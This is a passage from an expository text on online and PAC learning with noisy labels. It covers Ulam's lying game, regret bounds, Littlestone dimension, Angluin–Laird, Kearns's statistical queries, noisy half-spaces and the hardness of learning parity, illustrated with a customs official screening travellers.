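Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996) studied how close 72 is to the best possible in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, using a guessing game proposed by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a number from 1 to N, and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it. If all the answers are true, 20 questions are enough for 2^20 numbers, just as halving makes at most 20 mistakes with 2^20 rules. Ulam asked how many questions are needed if the first player may lie up to m times.

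Both problems reduce to moving chips along a row of bins numbered 0 to m. Each chip stands for a number in the guessing game or a rule in the learning problem, and all chips start in bin 0. In the guessing game, each answer moves the chips it contradicts up by one bin, and a chip that leaves bin m is out because its number would require more than m lies. In the learning problem, each mistaken prediction moves up the chips of the rules that made the same mistake. The official's prediction decides which chips move, as the answer does in Ulam's game, but the official wants the game to end quickly, while the player who answers wants to prolong it.

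This picture suggests a better voting scheme. Suppose at most one verdict is false, and count only the trials on which the official errs. If there are q of them, replace each rule with q + 1 variants: the rule itself and, for each of these trials, a copy with its answer reversed on that trial. Some variant of the target then fits every verdict, so halving never discards that variant. Halving starts with 2^20 (q + 1) variants and loses at least half at each mistake, so 2^q can't exceed 2^20 (q + 1). This means q is at most 24, four more than when every verdict is true.

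Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the learner can track these variants by keeping one weight per rule, a sum of binomial coefficients. For ten false labels, their bound is 55 mistakes, compared with 72 for Weighted Majority with β = 1/2 and 58 with a well-chosen β. They also proved that this binomial voting method is within one mistake of the best deterministic method when the class of rules is large enough, though the required number of rules grows doubly exponentially with the number of false labels. The proof uses Joel Spencer's strategy for the questioner in Ulam's game, which splits the remaining possibilities so evenly that the other player's choices stop mattering.

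No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 2m + log₂ N mistakes in general, so each false verdict may cause two mistakes. At high error rates the guarantee becomes worthless. If the best rule contradicts 2,500 verdicts out of 10,000, the well-chosen β guarantees at most about 5,390 mistakes, while tossing a coin would produce 5,000 on average.

### Verdicts with no assumptions

The factor of 2 arises because the opponent can see each prediction and then contradict it. If the class contains only the rules "flag everybody" and "flag nobody", the opponent can make a deterministic official wrong about all T travellers, yet one of the two rules is wrong about at most T/2 of them. Thomas Cover observed this in 1965. The usual remedy is to have the official predict at random, with probabilities set by the votes, and to make the opponent fix each verdict before seeing the prediction.

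The learner's *regret* is its number of mistakes minus those of the best rule in the class, both counted against the verdicts. Under the new terms, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, proved that some learner keeps its expected regret, on any sequence of T verdicts, below

√(½ · min(ln N, Ldim · ln T) · T)

With 2^20 rules and 10,000 travellers, this is about 263. If the best rule contradicts 2,500 verdicts, the official contradicts about 2,763 on average, a little over half of the deterministic bound.

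The ln N part was already known from weighted voting. The Ldim part was new, and it covers infinite classes, where it is impossible to give each rule a vote. Ben-David and colleagues replaced the rules with a finite pool of experts that can imitate all of them. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but reverses the algorithm's prediction on its own list of at most Ldim trials. It ignores the feedback and updates as if its own predictions had been correct.

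To see that the pool is rich enough, pick any rule in the class and imagine running the Standard Optimal Algorithm with that rule's answers as the verdicts. The algorithm would err on at most Ldim trials. The expert whose list consists of exactly those trials gives the same answers as the rule, from the first traveller to the last. There are at most about T^Ldim lists, and the logarithm of that number is Ldim · ln T. For a class of dimension 2 and 10,000 travellers, 50 million experts can stand in for infinitely many rules. (This is a proof that a learner exists, and hardly a practical one. Computing the Littlestone dimension is itself a hard problem.)

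The matching lower bound uses a tree of examples that the class shatters, with depth equal to the Littlestone dimension, Ldim. The opponent shows the learner the example at the root T/Ldim times in a row and labels it each time by tossing a fair coin, so any learner gets half of these labels wrong on average. Always predicting the label that comes up more often does better than this, by an amount that on average grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The opponent then follows the branch for the more common label and repeats the process with the next example. Because the class shatters the tree, some rule in the class gives the more common label at every step. The learner's expected regret, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best rule in the class, is therefore at least √(Ldim · T/8).

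In 2009, the two bounds differed by a factor of √(ln T). Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, credit a 2021 paper by Alon and colleagues with removing this factor, so that the best possible regret is of order √(Ldim · T) + Ldim. Filmus and colleagues then replaced T with m, the number of verdicts that the best rule contradicts, and showed that the optimal expected number of mistakes is m plus a term of order √(m · Ldim) + Ldim. If an official's teacher rarely errs, the wrong verdicts therefore add few mistakes, however long the job lasts.

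They also found the exact value for learners that randomise. The best achievable expected number of mistakes is half the average length of a walk down a shattered tree that picks each branch by a coin toss, using the shattered tree, complete or not, that makes this average largest. For the four bag rules the walk has two steps, so a randomised official expects one mistake, while a deterministic one may make two. For the million rules that each flag one kind of traveller, randomising barely helps. The tree with the longest average walk stops at the first "smuggler" and otherwise goes on to another kind of traveller. Its average length is close to 2, so the official still expects nearly one mistake.

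### The official who outperforms the searchers

Regret compares the official with the verdicts, which may be wrong. Ben-David and colleagues also studied the case where a true answer exists and the teacher's errors are random. The target belongs to the class, and each verdict is wrong with probability at most η_b, independently of the others. The probability may vary between travellers, so Massart noise is included. They counted only true mistakes, where the official's prediction differs from the target's, and proved that some learner keeps the expected number at or below

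min(ln N, Ldim · ln T) / (1 − 2√(η_b(1 − η_b)))

Suppose η_b = 0.25, with 2^20 rules and 10,000 travellers. The numerator is at most ln 2^20, about 13.9, and the denominator is about 0.134, so the official makes fewer than 104 true mistakes on average, or about 1% of the travellers. If a quarter of the verdicts really are wrong, the searchers who supply them make about 2,500 mistakes. The official is therefore much more accurate than the searchers, despite learning only from their verdicts. With a million travellers, the searchers would make about 250,000 mistakes, and the bound for the official would still be 104.

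The reason lies in how the votes change. In this version, every rule that disagrees with a verdict has its vote multiplied by √(η_b/(1 − η_b)), here about 0.577, whether or not the official erred. Consider a rule that disagrees with the target about the current traveller, and compare its vote with the target's. If the verdict is right, which has probability 3/4, the ratio of the two votes is multiplied by 0.577. If the verdict is wrong, the target loses instead, and the ratio is multiplied by 1/0.577, about 1.73. On average the ratio is multiplied by

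0.75 × 0.577 + 0.25 × 1.73 ≈ 0.866

so it falls by 13.4%. This is the 0.134 in the denominator, and the same quantity governed the direct comparison with the target in the batch setting.

Suppose rules with a share v of the total vote disagree with the target about a traveller. The official follows one of them with probability v, so v is also the chance of a true mistake. The logarithm of the ratio of the total vote to the target's vote starts at ln N, can't go below zero, and falls by at least 0.134v on average with each traveller. The expected number of true mistakes is therefore at most ln N / 0.134.

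So the official can make fewer mistakes than the searchers by combining evidence across cases, which they never do. Each search settles one case and is wrong a quarter of the time, but a verdict about one traveller also counts for or against rules that apply to thousands of others. This depends on the class being small. If every possible labelling of 10,000 distinct travellers were a rule in the class, the official could learn nothing about the next person from earlier verdicts and would be wrong half the time. The bound would be more than 50,000, which is useless for 10,000 travellers.

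Checking the official's predictions against the verdicts would not reveal the official's success. Even a perfect official would disagree with about 2,500 verdicts. Each true mistake adds only 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the expected number of disagreements, so the official's total would be at most about 52 higher than a perfect official's.

For some classes, random errors in the feedback increase the number of mistakes by more than a constant factor. One example is the class of rules that each flag a single kind of traveller. With correct verdicts, a learner need make only one mistake on this class, however many kinds there are. Ben-David and colleagues proved that with noisy verdicts, the number of mistakes must grow at least like the logarithm of the number of kinds. The opponent sends one traveller of each kind, then repeats the round. If there are n kinds and each verdict is wrong with probability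 η, about nη innocent kinds get the verdict "smuggler" in the first round, about nη² get it in both of the first two, and so on. Until roughly ln n / ln(1/η) rounds have passed, some innocent kind is likely to have at least as many "smuggler" verdicts as the guilty one.

### Errors that repeat themselves

The calculation of the average ratio assumes that each new verdict is right with probability at least 3/4, whatever happened before. A 25% error rate guarantees this when the errors are independent, but not in general.

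Suppose that, before the official starts work, chance decides for each kind of traveller whether the searchers will always judge that kind correctly or, with probability 1/4, always misjudge it. Each verdict on its own is still wrong with probability 1/4, but the hundredth verdict on violin cases repeats the first and adds no information about them. If the class lets the official decide about each kind separately, the official can do no better than copy the searchers, errors included. Such consistent errors are an obvious concern when the teacher is a person or another model.

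The regret bound of about 263 still holds, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the errors. But it guarantees only that the official agrees with the verdicts nearly as often as the best rule does, and here that rule may miss the same things the searchers miss.

### Other kinds of random error

The formula with η_b covers errors with a probability below 1/2. *Robust Online Classification* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) covers much more general random errors. For each traveller and each true answer, there is a set of possible distributions for the verdict, and an adversary may choose a different one each time. The verdict can also be something other than yes or no, such as "inconclusive". The learner knows the sets but not which distribution the adversary picks.

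The number of mistakes depends on how different the verdicts on smugglers look from the verdicts on innocent people. Wu and colleagues measured this by the squared *Hellinger distance* between two distributions p and q, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible verdicts. The *Hellinger gap* is the smallest squared distance between a distribution allowed for a smuggler and one allowed for an innocent traveller. If the gap is at least g for every traveller, some learner makes at most on the order of (ln N)²/g true mistakes, and for some classes every learner makes at least on the order of (ln N)/g. Neither bound depends on T.

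For random flips at rate η, the gap is 2(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))), twice the denominator in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. But the gap also applies to cases that their condition excludes. Suppose searches never incriminate an innocent person and find a smuggler's goods only one time in ten. Nine out of ten verdicts on smugglers are then wrong, well above the limit of 1/2. The gap is 2 − 2√0.9, about 0.103, roughly the same as for random flips at a rate of 34%. The official can still learn the rule because a "smuggler" verdict, though rare, is always correct.

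The method compares rules in pairs. For any two rules, Wu and colleagues built a test that makes few prediction errors, at most C with high probability, provided one of the two is the target. The official runs the tests for all pairs and drops any rule that has lost more than C times to some rival. The target is kept because it never loses that often. Any rule that has disagreed with the target more than 2C times is dropped, because it must have lost to the target more than C times. Tests between two wrong rules may be unreliable, but they can't eliminate the target. The official predicts with a rule picked at random from those that remain.

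This elimination adds a factor of about ln N on top of C, and C itself grows with ln N, which is why the upper bound contains a square. The gap between the known upper and lower bounds is wider for infinite classes. With yes-or-no labels, the upper bound is of order Ldim² (ln T)²/g, while the general lower bound from Wu and colleagues is of order Ldim/g.

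## Can the right rule be found in reasonable time?

The sample sizes for random flips assume a learner that can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. That may be impossible in practice when the class is large. Suppose the official records 60 yes-or-no attributes and considers every "and" rule, with negated attributes allowed. About 3,450 travellers are enough for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a noise rate of up to 20%, by the direct comparison with the target. But there are 3^60 such rules, about 4 × 10^28, and a computer checking a billion every second would need more than a trillion years.

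As in Valiant's model, an efficient method must run in time polynomial in the number n of attributes, 1/ε and 1/δ. For noisy labels, Angluin and Laird also let the time grow polynomially with 1/(1 − 2η_b), which increases as the labels get closer to coin tosses. Trying every rule is not efficient, because each extra attribute triples the work.

### Why minimising disagreements is hard

Angluin and Laird gave evidence that no search can always avoid checking most of the rules, even when each rule simply requires some of the attributes and ignores the rest. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any such rule has at most c disagreements with a given list of labelled examples. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a fast method of finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

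The proof starts from vertex cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. It can be described with a building that has n junctions (the vertices of a graph), some of which are joined by corridors (its edges). A guard at a junction can watch every corridor that meets there. The problem is to decide whether c guards can watch all the corridors.

Angluin and Laird turned this question into one about disagreements. They used one attribute for each junction and built the following list of examples:

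- For each junction, one positive example that lacks only that junction's attribute.
- For each corridor, n + 1 identical negative examples that lack only the attributes of its two ends.

Take three junctions in a row, with one corridor between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3. The list then has eleven examples:

| Source | x₁ x₂ x₃ | Label | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1 | 0 1 1 | positive | 1 |
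| Junction 2 | 1 0 1 | positive | 1 |
| Junction 3 | 1 1 0 | positive | 1 |
| Corridor 1–2 | 0 0 1 | negative | 4 |
| Corridor 2–3 | 1 0 0 | negative | 4 |

Each attribute that a rule requires adds one disagreement, because the rule rejects the positive example for that attribute's junction. A corridor adds no disagreements if the rule requires the attribute of at least one of its ends. Otherwise the rule accepts all four copies of the corridor's negative example, which adds four disagreements.

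| Attributes required | From junctions | From corridors | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| x₁ only, or x₃ only | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The best rule requires only x₂, and a single guard at junction 2 can watch both corridors. The same arithmetic works for any graph. Each unwatched corridor adds n + 1 disagreements, while a rule requiring all n attributes has only n. If c is at most n, a rule with at most c disagreements therefore corresponds to a placement of at most c guards that watches every corridor. Conversely, any placement of c guards that watches every corridor gives a rule with at most c disagreements. A fast method for computing the fewest possible disagreements would therefore solve the guard problem quickly.

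This theorem doesn't prove that the official's task is hard, because it concerns methods that work on every possible list of examples, including one built to encode a graph. The official's list is easier, since its answers come from a single target and only random flips have corrupted them. The official also needs only a rule with error below ε, which may not be the one with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird warned that their result applies only to the direct approach. Diochnos notes that for arbitrary labels, competing with the best "and" rule is NP-hard even for a learner that may answer with a half-space, so the assumption about the labels matters a good deal.

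The size of the class is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find the best rule. Diochnos gives the example of rules that depend only on how many attributes a traveller has. With 20 attributes there are 2^21 such rules, twice as many as the rules that require some attributes and ignore the rest. Yet the official can find the one with the fewest disagreements in a single pass through the data, by sorting the travellers into 21 groups by their number of attributes and taking a majority vote in each.

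### Testing clauses one at a time

Angluin and Laird avoided the obstacle for k-CNF formulas, a larger class that Valiant had studied. A *clause* joins up to k conditions with "or", such as "nervous or sweating", and a k-CNF formula joins any number of clauses with "and". The "and" rules are the case k = 1. With 20 attributes and k = 2, there are at most 1,681 clauses but at least 2^190 different rules, so Angluin and Laird judged each clause separately instead of comparing whole rules.

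They sorted the clauses by two probabilities. A clause is *important* if at least a small share Q_I of all travellers fail it. It is *harmful* if at least a share Q_H of all travellers satisfy the target but fail the clause, so a rule containing it would clear those smugglers. No clause of the target is harmful, because everybody who satisfies the target satisfies all its clauses.

Suppose the official's rule contains every important clause of the target and no harmful clause. It can then go wrong in only two ways:

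- It flags an innocent traveller who fails a target clause that the rule lacks. That clause must be unimportant, so fewer than a share Q_I of travellers fail it.
- It clears a smuggler who fails a clause that isn't in the target. That clause isn't harmful, so fewer than a share Q_H of travellers are smugglers who fail it.

If there are M clauses in all, the total error is below M(Q_I + Q_H), so thresholds of order ε/M keep it below ε.

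The official can measure importance directly, since random flips don't affect the travellers' attributes. Harm is less straightforward because it depends on the true labels. The solution is to look only at the travellers who fail a given clause. If the clause belongs to the target, all of them are innocent, so the share labelled "smuggler" is exactly η. For any other clause, let h be the true share of smugglers among the travellers who fail it. By the same sum that gave a rule's disagreement rate, the share labelled "smuggler" is then

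η + (1 − 2η)h

For a harmful clause h is at least Q_H, so this share exceeds η by at least (1 − 2η)Q_H.

Suppose the target is "nervous and travelling alone" and η = 0.2. Then 20% of calm travellers are falsely labelled "smuggler". The condition "has no suitcase" isn't part of the target. If 30% of travellers with suitcases are nervous and alone, then 38% of them are labelled "smuggler". The official keeps "nervous", because the rate among calm travellers matches η, and drops "has no suitcase", because the rate among travellers with suitcases is higher. One calm father with planted contraband no longer makes the official drop "nervous", because the official expects a fifth of calm travellers to have the wrong label.

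The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each clause, count the sampled travellers who fail it, and how many of those have the label "smuggler".
2. Set aside the clauses that hardly anyone fails.
3. Estimate η as the smaller of two numbers: the lowest share of "smuggler" labels found for any remaining clause, and the share of "innocent" labels in the whole sample.
4. Output all the remaining clauses whose share of "smuggler" labels is close to the estimate of η.

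Step 3 needs two numbers because the target may have no important clauses. In that case nearly everybody satisfies the target, so nearly every "innocent" label is false, and the share of all labels that are "innocent" is close to η. If the target has an important clause, that clause gives the right estimate. Neither number is likely to fall much below η, so taking the smaller one is safe.

The running time is polynomial in n^k, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and 1/(1 − 2η_b). The resulting formula has an error below ε with high probability. It may not have the fewest disagreements with the sample, so the method doesn't solve the NP-complete problem.

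### Learning from statistics alone

Angluin and Laird asked whether any class can be learned efficiently from clean labels but not from labels with a reasonable amount of noise. Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), made much of the question tractable by finding that the noise-tolerant methods all relied on frequencies in large samples, never on a single example.

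Kearns turned this into a model of learning in which the learner makes *statistical queries* instead of seeing examples. Each query consists of a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a tolerance α. The answer may be any number within α of the probability that a random, correctly labelled example has the property. For instance, the official could ask how likely a traveller is to be a calm smuggler, to within 0.01. An efficient learner can make only polynomially many queries, each about a property that is quick to check, and 1/α must also be polynomial.

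With clean labels, anyone can answer such a query by counting over a large sample. Kearns showed that noisy labels are also enough, because the clean probability can be calculated from quantities estimated from the noisy data.

For a given property, the inputs divide into those for which the label affects whether the property holds and those for which it doesn't. Let p₁ be the probability that the label matters, a the probability that it matters and the property holds with the true label, and b the probability that it doesn't matter and the property holds. The query is for P = a + b.

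Flipping the label has no effect on b. Where the label does make a difference, a flip turns a "yes" into a "no" and the reverse. The probability that the property holds for a noisy example is therefore

P_noisy = (1 − η)a + η(p₁ − a) + b = (1 − 2η)a + ηp₁ + b

Solving for a and adding b gives the clean probability:

P = (P_noisy − ηp₁ − b)/(1 − 2η) + b

The official can estimate P_noisy by counting noisy examples, and p₁ and b by looking at the attributes and ignoring the labels.

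Take the property "x_i = 0 and the label is 1", where x_i stands for nervousness and 1 for "smuggler". Suppose half of all travellers are calm, 6% of all travellers are calm smugglers, and η = 0.2. The label makes a difference only for calm travellers, so p₁ = 0.5. A nervous traveller never has the property, so b = 0. In the noisy data, the property holds for 80% of the calm smugglers and for 20% of the calm innocent travellers, who make up 44% of the total:

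0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.136

The noisy frequency is more than twice the true one, but the formula corrects it: (0.136 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.06.

Dividing by 1 − 2η also enlarges chance errors. With 1,000 travellers, the corrected estimate is typically off by about 0.017, compared with 0.0075 for a simple count of clean labels. With noisy labels, the official needs about five times as many travellers for the same precision.

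Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman showed that any statistical query breaks down into two queries that ignore the label and two that measure the average product of the label, coded as +1 or −1, and some function of the input (Reyzin 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). This gives another way to see why the correction works. Random flips don't affect the queries that ignore the label, and they multiply each average product by 1 − 2η.

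### What the noise costs

Kearns's theorem is that any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from examples with random classification noise, at any rate below 1/2. If the learner chooses its properties from a finite set Q and never needs a tolerance finer than α, the number of noisy examples required is of order

(1/(α(1 − 2η_b)))² · log(|Q|/δ) + (1/ε²) · log(1/(δα(1 − 2η_b)))

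If Q is infinite but has VC dimension d, then d · log(1/δ) replaces log(|Q|/δ). The number of queries enters only through a logarithm because the same sample can serve for all of them.

The second term accounts for not knowing η. The correction formula needs the noise rate itself, not just an upper bound. Kearns runs the learner once for each rate in a grid of possible values, then chooses the resulting rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy examples. Minimising disagreements is easy here because the list of candidates is short. For α = 0.01 and η_b = 0.2, a spacing of about 0.0018 is fine enough, which means fewer than 300 runs.

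The faster method needs more data. For "and" rules over n attributes, *Learning in the Presence of Noise* uses queries with a tolerance of ε/(8n). With 20 attributes, ε = 0.1 and η_b = 0.2, the squared factor in the theorem is about seven million, before multiplying by the logarithm. Counting disagreements for all 3.5 billion rules would need only about 1,250 travellers. The seven million comes from a general-purpose upper bound, but methods that rely on averages typically need some extra data. Kearns proved that for any class there are distributions on which the learner must ask queries with a tolerance of order ε or finer, and answering such a query by simple counting can take on the order of 1/ε² examples. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed grows only as about 1/ε.

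### Which classes the theorem covers

Kearns found that practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels was also learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity functions, which depend on whether the number of certain attributes that are true is odd or even.

Some existing methods needed little change. Others, such as the smallest-rectangle method for learning "medium build", depended on individual examples and had to be redesigned. Kearns's version divides each axis into thin slices that contain roughly equal numbers of men. In slices to the left of the true rectangle, the clean probability of the label "medium" is zero. The learner moves from left to right and puts the boundary at the first slice where its estimate of this probability is clearly above zero. It finds the other three sides the same way. A mislabelled 300-pound man no longer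 stretches the rectangle, because the correction formula allows for a share η of false labels in his slice.

Another example is the class of rules that require k attributes out of a much larger number n. Kearns adapted a clean-label method by David Haussler. The learner first uses queries to eliminate attributes that smugglers often lack. It then builds a rule from the rest, each time adding the attribute that clears the most innocent travellers whom the rule still flags. The target rule's k attributes together would clear all of these travellers, so at each step at least one attribute clears 1/k of them or more. After about k ln(1/ε) additions, at most a fraction ε of innocent travellers is still flagged. For k = 3 and ε = 0.1, that takes seven additions.

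The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n, as Winnow's mistakes do, so irrelevant attributes add few examples even when many labels are wrong. But it also grows with k³ and 1/ε⁴, whereas the number Haussler's method needs with clean labels grows only in proportion to k. Kearns left open whether this increase is necessary.

The theorem also covers noise rates that change over time, as when a careless searcher is on duty for a week and gets every verdict wrong. Kearns let an adversary fix a flip probability for each position in the sample before any traveller arrives, provided that the average stays below 1/2. The official can collect the whole sample and shuffle it before learning, which makes the errors look nearly like ordinary random flips. Shuffling works only if the error probability doesn't depend on who the traveller is.

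### Linear separators

Half-spaces, also called linear separators, were the hardest test of these ideas. Many practical classifiers use them.

Half-spaces are easy to learn under noise if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the boundary passes through the origin. A candidate's error is then proportional to the angle between its weight vector and the target's. Suppose η = 0.2 and a candidate disagrees with 35% of the labels. Its error is (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.25, so the angle is 0.25 × 180 = 45 degrees. Kearns's learner measures such angles for n independent directions and calculates the target's weights from them.

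Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron algorithm is the starting point when nothing is assumed about the distribution. Labels are +1 or −1, and inputs are scaled to have length at most 1. The target rule labels each input x with the sign of w*·x, a weighted sum of its attributes, where w* has length 1. Its *margin* is γ if no input lies closer than γ to the boundary. The Perceptron starts with w = 0 and, after each wrong prediction, adds the input times its label to w. Each update increases w·w* by at least γ and the squared length of w by at most 1. After m mistakes, mγ ≤ w·w* ≤ √m, so m is at most 1/γ², which is 100 for a margin of 0.1.

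With flipped labels, the updates never stop, because even the target fails to match a share η of the labels. Once w is nearly right, most updates come from false labels and push w in the wrong direction.

Bylander (1994), in *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise*, fixed this by averaging over many misclassified examples before each update and adding a correction vector, the mean of the normalised examples. A short calculation shows why this kind of correction works. Let A + B be the average of all inputs, each multiplied by its true label, where A comes from the inputs that w misclassifies and B from the rest. The average Perceptron update is A with clean labels and (1 − η)A − ηB with noisy labels. The average of all inputs, each multiplied by its noisy label, is (1 − 2η)(A + B). Adding η/(1 − 2η) times this average to the noisy update gives A, the clean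 update.

Bylander's algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the inverse of the margin, but the margin can shrink exponentially with n. This happens, for example, with a half-space that compares two n-digit binary numbers, because its weights must double from each digit to the next. A small margin is no obstacle when the labels are clean, because linear programming can still find, in polynomial time, a half-space that fits them all. This approach usually fails with noisy labels, because no half-space fits them all.

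Blum, Frieze and colleagues (1996), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Learning Noisy Linear Threshold Functions*, removed the dependence on the margin. They proved that one can always discard a small fraction of the inputs so that none of the rest is extremely far out in any direction. More precisely, for every direction v, the largest value of (v·x)² among the remaining inputs is at most β times the average, where β is polynomial in n and in the number of bits used to write each input.

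In the direction of the target's weights, this means that at least a share 1/(2β) of the inputs have a squared distance from the boundary of at least half the average. A modified Perceptron can do well on these inputs. A rule that gets them right and guesses on the others is correct noticeably more than half the time, and *boosting*, a standard technique, combines many such weak rules into an accurate one. This gives a polynomial-time learner for half-spaces under random flips, for any distribution of inputs. Its output may be a combination of half-spaces, but Edith Cohen's *Learning Noisy Perceptrons by a Perceptron in Polynomial Time* (1997) showed how to obtain a single one.

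### Paying for speed with data

These results show that half-spaces can be learned efficiently under random flips, but the methods use more examples than would be needed with unlimited computing time. Recent work studies how many extra examples an efficient method needs, mostly for half-spaces with a margin.

With clean labels, the Perceptron is efficient and needs only about 1/(γ²ε) examples, which is the best possible (Diakonikolas and Zarifis). When labels are flipped at random at a fixed rate η, about the same number of examples is still enough if computing time is unlimited. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple efficient learner that uses about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, down from a previous best of 1/(γ⁴ε²). Here ε is the amount by which the rule's rate of disagreement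 with the noisy labels exceeds η, which equals its error on the true labels times 1 − 2η.

The learner changes w after every example, whether or not the prediction agreed with the label. With η = 0.2, it moves w by 0.2 units towards the prediction if the label agrees with it, and by 0.8 away if it doesn't. When the prediction is correct, the label agrees 80% of the time, so the average movement is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. When the prediction is wrong, the label disagrees 80% of the time, so the average movement is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 in the right direction. False labels therefore add random variation to the movement of w but don't systematically push it in the wrong direction.

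Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave evidence that the factor 1/ε² is unavoidable for fast methods. With a noise rate of 1/3, an efficient statistical-query learner needs at least about 1/(√γ · ε²) examples. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the three figures are:

| | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enough with unlimited computing time | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 |
| Lower bound for efficient statistical-query learners | 1/(√γ · ε²) | 32,000 |
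| Enough for the efficient learner | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1,000,000 |

No one has yet closed the gap between the last two rows. The lower bound also applies to a family of methods called low-degree polynomial tests, but it doesn't rule out every algorithm.

The hard cases in the proof are rules that answer "yes" for only about a fraction ε of the inputs, which lie in an unknown direction. If the learner knew the direction, it could examine just those inputs, and the noise on the rest wouldn't matter. Without that knowledge, it has to test one direction after another, and testing one gives almost no information about the others. Each test has to detect an effect of size about ε in an average, which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

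*Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) confirms that rare answers cause the difficulty when the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in n dimensions. Let p be the probability of the rarer answer. The paper's efficient learner uses about n/ε + n/max(p, ε)² examples, and the lower bound for efficient statistical-query methods has √n in place of n in the second term. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs around 10,000 examples if both answers are equally common, but about a million if one occurs only 1% of the time, as might happen at a customs post where few travellers are smugglers.

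Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, also reached the efficient figure for Massart noise. *Efficient Learning of Linear Perceptrons* gives a learner for completely arbitrary errors. It classifies at least as many points correctly as any half-space classifies correctly with a chosen margin. For a fixed margin it runs in polynomial time, but its running time isn't polynomial in the inverse of the margin. The paper proves that no method with this guarantee can achieve that unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

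## Are some rules easy to learn from clean labels and hard from noisy ones?

Angluin and Laird left this as their main open question. Kearns's theorem implies that the answer can be yes only for a class that cannot be learned efficiently from statistical queries. The leading candidate is the class of *parity functions*.

A parity function checks a chosen set of attributes and outputs "yes" when a traveller has an odd number of them. With n attributes there are 2^n such functions, one for each set. A parity function is unlikely to identify smugglers, but computers routinely use parity, for instance to detect errors in stored data.

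### Solving for the rule

Let c_i be 1 if the rule uses attribute i, and 0 if it doesn't. Each clean example then gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three attributes and the official sees these examples:

| x₁ x₂ x₃ | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 |

Adding the top and bottom equations cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the top one gives c₁ = 1, so the rule uses attributes 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. It takes about n³ steps, and slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to determine the rule.

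If the label of the bottom example is flipped, the same steps give c₃ = 0, c₂ = 1 and c₁ = 0. One wrong label has changed all three answers, and the official concludes that the rule uses attribute 2 alone.

When every input is equally likely, the new rule is no more accurate than a coin toss. If two parities differ, there is an attribute that one uses and the other ignores. Switching that attribute on or off changes only one of the two answers, so the rules agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. More examples would produce contradictory equations, but elimination doesn't show which label is wrong.

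### How errors pile up

Elimination works by adding examples together, and a sum of labels is right only if an even number of them are wrong. With η = 0.1, two labels are both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01, so their sum is right with probability 0.82. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives the probability for s labels as ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

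| Labels added, at η = 0.1 | Probability that the sum is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 58% |
| 16 | 51% |
| 50 | 50.0007% |

With 100 attributes, elimination typically computes each c_i from about 50 labels, so the result is practically random.

By the direct comparison with the target, about 360 examples are enough to identify a parity of 100 attributes with 95% probability at this noise rate, because every wrong parity disagrees with the correct one on half of the inputs. But finding the correct parity by counting disagreements for every rule means checking 2^100 rules, about 10^30.

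The official can work much faster by picking 100 examples, hoping all their labels are right, solving the equations, and testing the solution on the other examples. The test is reliable because the target disagrees with about 10% of the labels and any other parity with about half. All 100 labels are right about once in 38,000 attempts, and a computer can easily make that many. With 1,000 attributes, the official needs 1,000 correct labels, and the chance falls to about one in 10^46. Eugene Prange proposed this kind of method in the 1960s for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* that it runs in polynomial time only for noise rates up to order log n/n.

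### Why statistical queries reveal almost nothing

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random over n binary attributes, and the learner asks how often the label equals the parity of attributes 1 and 3. The answer is 1 if the target is that parity and exactly 1/2 if it is any other parity. The query therefore tests only one of the 2^n possible parities.

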